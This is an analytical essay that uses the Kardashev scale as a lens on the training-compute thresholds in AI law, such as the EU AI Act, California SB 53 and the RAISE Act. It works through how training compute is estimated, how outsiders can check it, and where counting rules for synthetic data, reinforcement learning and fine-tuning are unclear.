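# The Kardashev Scale as a Model for Compute Thresholds in AI Law

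## The Kardashev scale and the case for copying it

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they command. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, proposed it in 1964 in a short paper on radio signals from other worlds. Its three types are a civilisation with about the technology of Earth, one that uses the whole output of its star, and one that uses energy on the scale of a galaxy. Astronomers who look for extraterrestrial technology still use the scale. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces such technology might leave, introduces it before discussing planets around other stars.

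AI law uses a similar device, the compute threshold. Lawmakers pick an amount of computation, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, and attach duties to any AI model trained with more than that. Both schemes replace something hard to assess (how advanced a civilisation is, how dangerous a model might be) with one physical quantity, marked off in powers of ten. Given these similarities, AI law could go further and sort models on a Kardashev-style ladder, with heavier duties on each rung. Whether it should depends on why Kardashev's scale works, and on whether computation behaves for AI models as power does for civilisations.

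### Power, energy and computation

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 x 10^12 joules.

Computation has the same pair of quantities, with confusingly similar abbreviations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia AI processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need about 53,000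 of them for a week or about 1,000 for a year. The larger cluster is about fifty times faster, but both perform the same total number of operations.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25. The base-10 logarithm, log10, counts orders of magnitude. For example, log10 of 1,000 is 3. When quantities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, people usually work with the logarithm and ignore smaller differences.

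An AI model uses computation in two phases, training and inference. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on data and adjusts its parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process. In inference, the finished model uses computation each time it answers a question or carries out a task. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations apply to training.

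Laws that set compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for the risk of serious harm, which is harder to measure. Compute stands in for capability (what a model can do), and capability stands in for risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for what happens when a legal rule relies on a poor proxy. A speed limit also relies on a proxy, and it works tolerably because the physics relating speed to the danger of a crash does not change from year to year.

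### What Kardashev was estimating

Kardashev's problem was a practical one in radio astronomy. As Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, recounts, he asked how powerful an extraterrestrial transmission would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up. The answer was a very large number, and the three types came out of it:

- Type I is a civilisation with roughly the technology that humanity had when Kardashev wrote, and a power of about 4 x 10^12 watts, his estimate for humanity in 1964.
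- Type II is "capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", about 4 x 10^26 watts, the output of the Sun.
- Type III is "in possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy", about 4 x 10^37 watts, the output of a hundred billion Suns.

In this scheme the civilisations of Types II and III do the transmitting, and those of Type I, humanity among them, listen.

The arithmetic behind this shows why power was the right thing to measure. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, describes how Kardashev turned watts into information. He took a transmitter that sends equally in all directions, worked out how much of its power a distant receiver would collect, and divided by a fixed noise energy for each bit, 100 times Boltzmann's constant times the noise temperature. With P for the transmitter's power, A for the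 area of the receiving antenna, d for the distance, k for Boltzmann's constant and T for the noise temperature:

bits per second = (P x A / 4πd²) / (100 x k x T)

With an antenna of 100,000 square metres and a noise temperature of 10 kelvin, a transmitter with the output of the Sun could send about a billion bits a second across 50,000 light-years (about half the width of the Milky Way), while one with all of humanity's 1964 power could send about one bit a day. Both the powers and the bit rates differ by fourteen orders of magnitude, because bit rate is proportional to power in the formula. Power is still a proxy for what an astronomer wants to know, which is whether a signal will arrive, since a civilisation need not spend its power on transmitters. But the link between the proxy and the target is a law of physics, so it does not vary between transmitters or over time.

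Kardashev described his own estimates as "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature". In a review of the scale's first fifty years, Ćirković (2016) argues that later writers forgot that Kardashev meant the types as a practical guide to what a search might find, not based on any deep theory of alien intelligence. Ćirković attributes the scale's longevity to its focus on detectability.

Ćirković explains the scale's three types by the way matter in the universe clumps together. He argues that planets, stars and galaxies are the main classes of object astronomers can observe, with large gaps between them, and that anything that lives on energy has to follow the same clumping. On this view, the lines between the types fall in gaps that already exist in nature. Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, offers a less grand explanation, reported in Space.com's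 *The Kardashev scale*. He thinks Kardashev chose reference points that people could easily picture, and says he is "almost tempted to say it's a publicity stunt". The two accounts are compatible. The output of a star is easy to picture because stars are distinct objects. On either account, the cut-offs refer to objects that exist independently of the scale, whereas a round number of operations does not.

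### Sagan's index and the drift of Type I

Kardashev's types are very far apart, fourteen orders of magnitude from I to II and eleven from II to III. Carl Sagan, the American astronomer, wanted something finer. In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973) he proposed that Type 1.0 should mean a civilisation using 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, Type 1.1 one using 10^17 watts, and so on, so that each whole type spans ten orders of magnitude. The even spacing that people now associate with Kardashev is Sagan's. Sagan gave the series in words, and later writers turned it into a formula:

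K = (log10 P - 6) / 10

P is the civilisation's power in watts and K is its place on the scale, the Kardashev index. Gurses starts from a world energy supply of 600.3 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives 1.9 x 10^13 watts, which has a base-10 logarithm of 13.28. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives humanity a K of 0.73. Sagan put the civilisation of his day at "something like Type 0.7".

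| Type | Kardashev's figure (watts) | K for that figure | Figure with even spacing (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 x 10^12 | 0.66 | 10^16 |
| II | 4 x 10^26 | 2.06 | 10^26 |
| III | 4 x 10^37 | 3.16 | 10^36 |

Errors in the underlying estimate have little effect on a logarithmic index like this one. If the estimate of humanity's power use were wrong by a factor of two, K would move by 0.03 and no conclusion about the search for aliens would change. An error of that size matters much more under a statutory compute threshold, where it can decide whether a company has any legal duties.

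The table also shows that the definition of Type I has changed. Kardashev based it on the Earth of 1964, so by his figures humanity passed it decades ago and now uses nearly five times the Type I amount. By Sagan's figure of 10^16 watts, humanity is short of Type I by a factor of about 500. Most people first meet a third definition, in which a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that falls on its planet. According to Gurses, the earliest instance of this definition that the researcher Gray could find dates from 1994, thirty years after Kardashev's paper. Earth intercepts about 1.7 x 10^17 watts of sunlight, some 9,000 times what humanity uses. Writers also mix the definitions. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) defines Type I as the starlight that strikes a planet but gives it Sagan's 10^16 watts, which for Earth is too low by a factor of 17.

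"Type I" has had at least three meanings, the largest more than 40,000 times the smallest. Nielsen considers most of the later versions reasonable, but complains that readers can no longer tell which one a writer means. He finds a related ambiguity in Kardashev's own wording, which defines Type II both by a number of watts and by the output of the civilisation's "own star". A civilisation around a red dwarf could harness all of its star's light and remain far below 4 x 10^26 watts. The formula removes this ambiguity by giving each type a fixed power, whatever the civilisation's star. People who write AI rules face a similar choice. They can define the models they care about relative to the field, as the most capable of their time, or by a fixed number.

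Sagan also added a lettered scale for stored information, in which Type A has a million bits and each further letter means ten times as many. He thought that what we have received from ancient Greece would rate a C, and that Athens under Pericles probably held enough to rate an E. He rated his own civilisation, at 10^14 bits, an H (strictly counted, it is an I), which made humanity 0.7H. Nielsen notes that in a 1985 paper Kardashev also listed the mass of a civilisation's constructions and the volume of its information beside the power it consumes. Gray's extension of the scale, published in 2020, ran the power series from 10^6 watts to 10^46, roughly the scale of the observable universe, and gave information, population and mass of constructions an index each. Gurses adds an index for the energy used per operation. These authors all kept power as one coordinate, and none of them used it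 to measure information or the other quantities.

### The legal lines as amounts of energy

The watts in Kardashev's scale can be related to the operations counted in AI law because hardware uses energy for every operation. Sharma uses this relation to estimate how much machine computation each Kardashev type could support, with 10^12 FLOP per joule as a working figure for 2026. Sharma sets the figure well below what chip makers advertise because real workloads also use energy for moving data and cooling, and because chips are idle part of the time.

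At that efficiency, 10^25 FLOP takes 10^13 joules, or about 2.8 GWh, and 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 GWh. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, priced both thresholds for Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 40% efficiency and $2 per chip-hour. The H100's peak speed in that format is about 2 x 10^15 FLOP/s, so on these assumptions 10^26 FLOP needs some 35 million chip-hours and costs around $70 million, and 10^25 FLOP costs around $7 million. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 35 million chip-hours would use up to about 24 GWh before cooling, which is close to the 28 GWh estimate.

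These are small amounts of electricity. Sharma cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 15,000 times the energy needed for a 10^26 FLOP run. If all of humanity's power went into computing at the efficiency Sharma uses, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP in half a second.

The conversion changes with the efficiency of the hardware. The table below applies two other efficiencies that Sharma lists, one measured on a scientific supercomputer running a standard benchmark and one taken from the specifications of a 2026 AI chip.

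| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Energy for 10^25 FLOP | Energy for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit arithmetic | 5.9 x 10^10 | 47 GWh | 470 GWh |
| Sharma's working figure for 2026 | 10^12 | 2.8 GWh | 28 GWh |
| Nvidia R200, 4-bit training, advertised peak | 1.8 x 10^13 | 0.15 GWh | 1.5 GWh |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 300. Part of that comes from better engineering and part from coarser arithmetic, since a 4-bit operation does much less than a 64-bit one. If a lawmaker copied Kardashev literally and set a threshold in units of energy, more computation would therefore fit under it with every generation of chips. Counting operations avoids this problem but doesn't account for better training methods, which let developers get more capability out of each operation.

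Even after the units agree, Kardashev's scale measures a rate, while a training threshold measures a total. Suppose a developer spreads a 10^25 FLOP run over 90 days, at 10^12 FLOP per joule. The average power is 1.3 megawatts, which Sagan's formula puts at K = 0.01. If the developer takes a year over the same run, the power falls to about 0.3 megawatts and K is slightly negative. The run's legal status is the same because the total is still 10^25 FLOP. Power and total can even rank two runs in opposite order, since a brief run on a huge cluster may draw far more power than a long run on a small one and still perform fewer operations.

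Because it is based on a rate, a civilisation's Kardashev type also describes its present condition, and it falls if the civilisation's power stations stop. A model's training total is fixed once training ends, however many people then use the model and however much computation they give it. A legal threshold on hardware capacity is closer to Kardashev's measure than a training threshold is. Heim and Koessler point out that the US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, had both. It required reports on the possession of computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, whether the owner meant to use them to train models or to run them.

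### The argument for copying the scale

There is no sign that any legislator drew on the Kardashev scale when setting a compute threshold. The scale has appeared in at least one regulator's files, but only as an applicant's rhetoric. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres in orbit. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted them to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI". The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeats SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Such a civilization would use about thirteen orders of magnitude more power than humanity does now, and the phrase sets no legal line. Treating the Kardashev scale as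 a model for AI law is therefore an analytical comparison, used to find out what a threshold scheme has to assume. It does not explain where the existing thresholds came from.

The proposal is that the law should sort AI models into tiers by training compute, with boundaries at fixed powers of ten, and set each model's duties by its tier. This would copy the form of the Kardashev scale, which measures one physical quantity logarithmically and divides its subjects into classes at fixed thresholds. The law could not copy the scale's spacing, because a tenfold increase in power, equivalent to the step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, is only a tenth of a Kardashev type on Sagan's index. An argument for the proposal needs five premises.

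1. Outsiders can count compute and check the count.
2. Each tenfold increase in training compute marks a step in capability.
3. A fixed line keeps its meaning over time.
4. The training total captures the computation that matters.
5. One level of capability can stand for every danger the law addresses.

The analogy looks strongest in the claim that outsiders can count and check compute. A civilisation cannot easily hide its use of a star's output, and astronomers can look for it without the civilisation's cooperation. For AI, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is easy to calculate, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that the companies that rent out computing power could verify it without learning a developer's secrets. Few other facts about a model are available so early; tests of its abilities, for example, have to wait until the model exists. Because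 large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also has the advantage of leaving small developers alone without a separate exemption.

The claim that a tenfold increase in compute marks a step needs more support than scaling laws provide. These laws are regular relationships that researchers have found between the compute spent on training and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Heim and Koessler rely on them when they say that compute tracks capability and, through capability, risk. The relationships support a ranking, in which more compute tends to mean a more capable model, but they do not by themselves determine where one tier should end and the next begin. Kardashev could divide his scale by planets, stars and galaxies. An advocate of compute tiers needs either a comparable basis or an argument that tiers can do without one.

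A fixed threshold goes out of date much faster for training compute than for humanity's power use. Kardashev assumed that power use would grow by 1% a year, which put Type II some 3,200 years off. Nielsen, writing in 2014, gives the actual growth of the previous decade as 2.3% a year, fast enough for a tenfold rise in about a century. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute for the largest models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010, a pace that gives a tenfold rise in 20 months. Humanity has moved from 0.66 to 0.73 on the Kardashev index in the six decades since Kardashev's paper appeared. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by more than eight orders of magnitude in fourteen years, which would cover most of the distance between two types at Sagan's spacing. Many projects can pass a compute threshold before the first court case ends, even if only the largest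 reached it when the legislature adopted it. Whether the threshold then still picks out the models that lawmakers had in mind depends on how capability has changed in the meantime.

The premise about the training total has no counterpart in Kardashev's scheme, because he counted all of a civilisation's power, at whatever stage of its history it was used. A training threshold leaves out all computation after release. That is harmless if a model's abilities are fixed by then, but less so if they grow with the amount of computation users run it with.

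The two scales differ most in purpose on the last premise, that one level of capability can stand for every danger. Kardashev wanted to judge only whether a signal could get across, and power is a suitable measure of that. Lawmakers are worried about several dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. The same capability also has good uses. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who wondered whether 10^26 might be the size of model needed to cure cancer. This is a weak objection to thresholds, because requiring developers to report or test a model does not ban them from building it. But it does show that the number indicates little about what a model is for.

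How many of the premises must hold, and how closely, depends on how the law uses the threshold. According to the same ABC News report, the people who wrote the early thresholds acknowledged that these were an imperfect starting point. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and examine the model, the results would determine which safeguards the model needs, and regulators would revise the threshold as the technology changed. A filter of this kind requires only that outsiders can measure compute and that compute roughly tracks capability. It can catch some harmless models without doing much harm, and if regulators do revise the threshold, its meaning doesn't have to stay fixed. If a Kardashev-style ladder sets duties by tier alone, there is no later stage to correct a wrong classification, so all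 five premises must hold closely.

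## Compute thresholds in AI law and how compute is counted

A scale of compute thresholds works only if outsiders can count compute and check the count. Several laws already rely on this, with thresholds ranging from 10^23 to 10^26 operations. The consequences of crossing a threshold differ considerably between jurisdictions.

### The lines and their legal status

The lowest line is European. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, but gives no number for what makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. It treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The figure is only an indication, and a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech stays outside however much compute went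 into it. (The revoked US order on AI also had a 10^23 line, for models trained mainly on biological data. The two are unrelated.)

The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 survey of these definitions, explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, notes that the EU can also directly designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

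American lawmakers have mostly used a training threshold of 10^26 operations. It first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters: a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data centre, equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the training threshold remained in use because state legislators had already adopted it in their own bills.

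California came first, with SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act originally also included a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and a clause covering distilled models (models trained on a stronger model's outputs). According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York dropped both in March 2026 and adopted California's language. Illinois SB 315 uses the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as enacted.

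| Line | Source and date | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | In use, as an indication | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, 2024 | In force; duties since August 2025 | A rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate, report incidents and secure the model |
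| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |
| 10^26 operations | California SB 53, September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers |
| 10^26 operations | New York RAISE Act, December 2025, amended March 2026 | Enacted; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
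| 10^26 operations | Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Enacted | Similar to California, plus compulsory third-party evaluation |
| 10^26 operations | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Audits and transparency reports |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports on the location and capacity of computing clusters |

The three state laws use the same compute threshold but impose different duties. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. CSIS reports that legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement before the bills became law, whereas Illinois kept it. Penalties in California can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's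 SB 53* (2026).

These statutes have tiers, but the upper tier depends on revenue. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when deploying it, report incidents, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must also write and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Two developers with the same revenue have the same duties under SB 53 even if one trains with 2 x 10^26 operations and the other with 10^28.

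A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, came closer to a Kardashev-style ladder. Its definitions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, sort AI systems into numbered tiers of concern. Tier 1 is for systems without capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and "initially" a system would belong there if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. The tier is therefore defined by capability, with compute as a starting assumption until the new regulator had a better measure. Among enacted laws, the EU's comes closest, with two compute thresholds a hundredfold apart, and it also lets evidence about capability override the upper one.

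Congress has not settled on a federal threshold. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, its frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 4 December, Trahan had revised it and there were two rival bills. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could face a federal threshold and several state thresholds at once (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

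### The dispute over a 10^25 line

The main American argument about where to draw the line began with a proposal from a developer. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, published a framework for federal regulation. It would cover a developer only if the developer meets both of two conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

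In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again asked Congress to legislate, an appeal covered in Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to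 Regulate AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argues that compliance has fixed costs, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small rival.

Sacks has a point if compute is considered alone, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs around $7 million at Clark's 2024 prices, which a well-funded startup can afford. But Anthropic's framework also has the money test, which neither EconoTimes nor 24/7 Wall St. mentions in reporting the objection. A startup that spends $7 million on a training run and earns $20 million a year would fall well outside the framework. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful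 of promising startups arguably could, because competitive models now cost billions of dollars to develop. Startups spending that much would be young companies, but they would not be small.

The objection therefore depends on the text of the bill Congress votes on. Sacks would be right from the first day if the bill had only the compute threshold. If it kept both conditions, his objection would hold only "eventually", because more companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows.

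Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports their complaints that evaluators could certify themselves, that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model, and that the bill would override the three state laws. None of these complaints is about where the bill sets its compute threshold. A legislature can attach light or heavy duties to any threshold, so it is hard to say whether 10^25 is too low without knowing which duties come with it.

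### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler favour compute because it can be counted, is known early and can be checked by outsiders. They consider it much more suitable as a first filter than the other proposed metrics. They think that existing rules largely use it that way and leave the choice of safeguards to later evaluations, and the laws in force support this. No threshold in the table prescribes a particular safeguard. In California, a large developer above the compute threshold must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and what it does in response, but it chooses its own capability thresholds and mitigations. In Europe, the developer has to evaluate the model and act on the result. In comments to a Californian working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also called compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and recommended pairing them with capability evaluations,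 exemptions and tiered requirements.

Because compute can be known early, a law can apply before a model is finished. SB 53 covers a person who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will.

California's procedure for revising its threshold favors measurability. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. AGORA's copy of California SB 53 (2025) lists five factors the department must consider: comparable thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify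 it. The list does not include how closely a measure tracks danger, although the review is meant to keep the definition on models at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a law to change the number.

### Two ways of counting

Engineers estimate the total number of training operations from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it, rather than counting each operation.

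The first formula uses the model's size and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. When a model processes a token in the forward pass, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about 4 operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, because the computer has to calculate how both the parameters and the signals passing between layers affect the error. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token.

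The second formula uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips x peak speed x time x utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for one another.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the figures for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

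6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) = 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware estimate, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is 1.11 x 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 x 10^14 FLOP/s. Meta gave its utilisation as 38% to 43%, so 40% is a fair middle value:

(1.11 x 10^11) x (9.9 x 10^14) x 0.40 = 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher, probably because the chip-hours include interruptions and later stages of training that the first calculation leaves out. The difference has no legal effect here, since both estimates are roughly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. It could matter for a model estimated at 9 x 10^24, because a figure 16% higher would exceed the European threshold.

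Some mistakes are much larger than 16%. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. Using the total for a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would overstate the compute twentyfold. In the hardware formula, the peak speed has to match the number format, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Confusion over units is also common. CSIS expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" in its account of training thresholds, although the thresholds count total operations.

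The legal texts also differ over which operations count. The EU counts floating-point operations. The American definitions count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in integer arithmetic. Both wordings give a 4-bit operation the same weight as a 16-bit one.

### What an outsider can check

Astronomers can look for Kardashev's civilisations without the civilisations' cooperation, but a finished model contains no comparable trace of the compute used to train it. If a developer releases the parameters, anyone can count them, but the files do not contain the number of training tokens. If the developer keeps the parameters private, an outsider has neither number.

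Hardware use is easier to inspect. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and Heim and Koessler base their claim that outsiders can verify compute on this. The company does not know how much of the chips' capacity was used unless it monitors the work or the customer provides logs. Without that figure, it can calculate only the maximum possible compute, which assumes that every chip ran at full speed throughout. For Llama 3.1 405B, that maximum is 1.1 x 10^26 operations. Someone who knew only the chip-hours could not have ruled out that the model had crossed the American threshold, although its actual compute was less than half the threshold.

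An outsider with billing records can estimate a run's compute to within a factor of two or three, and one with access to the logs can estimate it much more precisely. Either estimate is precise enough for thresholds set a factor of ten apart, unless the run is close to a threshold. Both checks depend on someone's cooperation, though, and they are less reliable when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside supplier keeps separate records. A developer can also split a run among several suppliers, none of which sees the total.

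Electricity use is the nearest equivalent to Kardashev's signal. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 GWh at Sharma's working efficiency, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But electricity readings don't show whether a data centre is training or running inference, or which model it is training. The revoked order's cluster threshold was therefore easier to police from outside than any training threshold. Inspectors can count chips, buildings and power connections, which stay in place after the work is done.

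Training compute is harder for outsiders to count and check than the energy use Kardashev considered, but not impossible. Regulators cannot observe it from a distance, but they can audit it, as tax authorities audit a company's income. An audit needs rules about what to include in the total, and those rules are less settled than the arithmetic.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The formula with the factor of 6 covers only training a model on a fixed body of text. Before release, developers now also train models on synthetic data, which other models generate for that purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well.

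A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its main training run takes 9 x 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best tenth.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 x 10^11 x 15 x 10^12 | 9.0 x 10^24 | 9.0 x 10^24 |
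| Training on the selected attempts | 6 x 10^11 x 10^12 | 0.6 x 10^24 | 9.6 x 10^24 |
| Writing all the attempts | 2 x 10^11 x 10 x 10^12 | 2.0 x 10^24 | 1.16 x 10^25 |

Generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter, since it involves only the forward pass. The model stays below 10^25 operations if the count includes only the steps that changed its parameters. Counting the generated attempts as well, most of which the developer threw away, brings the total above that threshold, and the law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The grader's computation could add more.

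Synthetic data can shift the total further. Suppose 5 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens came from a larger model with a trillion active parameters. Generating them took 2 x 10^12 x 5 x 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP, more compute than the main training run.

The EU has the broader rule. A recital to the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that guides its interpretation, counts computation across all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On a plain reading, that includes the discarded attempts. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether this covers only the updates to the model or also the attempts and the grading. It does not mention synthetic data, so a Californian developer could argue that making the data is not part of the training run, and a regulator could reply that the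 run would have been impossible without it.

The broad count is closer to the purpose of the law, because computation spent on better data does make a better model, but the narrow count is easier to verify. A developer that downloads a synthetic dataset may not know how much compute was used to produce it, and if ten developers train on the same dataset, a broad rule could count all of that compute toward each developer's total. It is also unclear whether to count abandoned experiments, which help a developer learn how to train the next model but contribute nothing to its parameters. The Center for AI Policy's bill excluded them by counting only the final run.

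### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The hardest question in calculating the total is whose computation to count. Thousands of firms fine-tune open models, training them a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 x 10^21 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of what Meta used to train it. The firm's model is well above the European threshold if Meta's computation counts toward the total, and far below it if only the fine-tuning counts.

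Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP, some five thousand times the compute of the fine-tuning job above. If the firm cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

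California's answer is less clear because two definitions in SB 53 lead to different results. Under the definition of a frontier model, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A lightly tuned copy of an open model that took 2 x 10^26 operations to train is therefore a frontier model. But the duties fall on a frontier developer, defined as someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A firm that used 10^21 operations for fine-tuning has not used that much.

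The more natural reading is that the original compute does not count toward the firm's own duties. This spares small firms and fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but it leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 6 x 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues the training with another 6 x 10^25. The total of 1.2 x 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 itself, so neither would owe the state a transparency report. The statute adds affiliates together only when it measures revenue.

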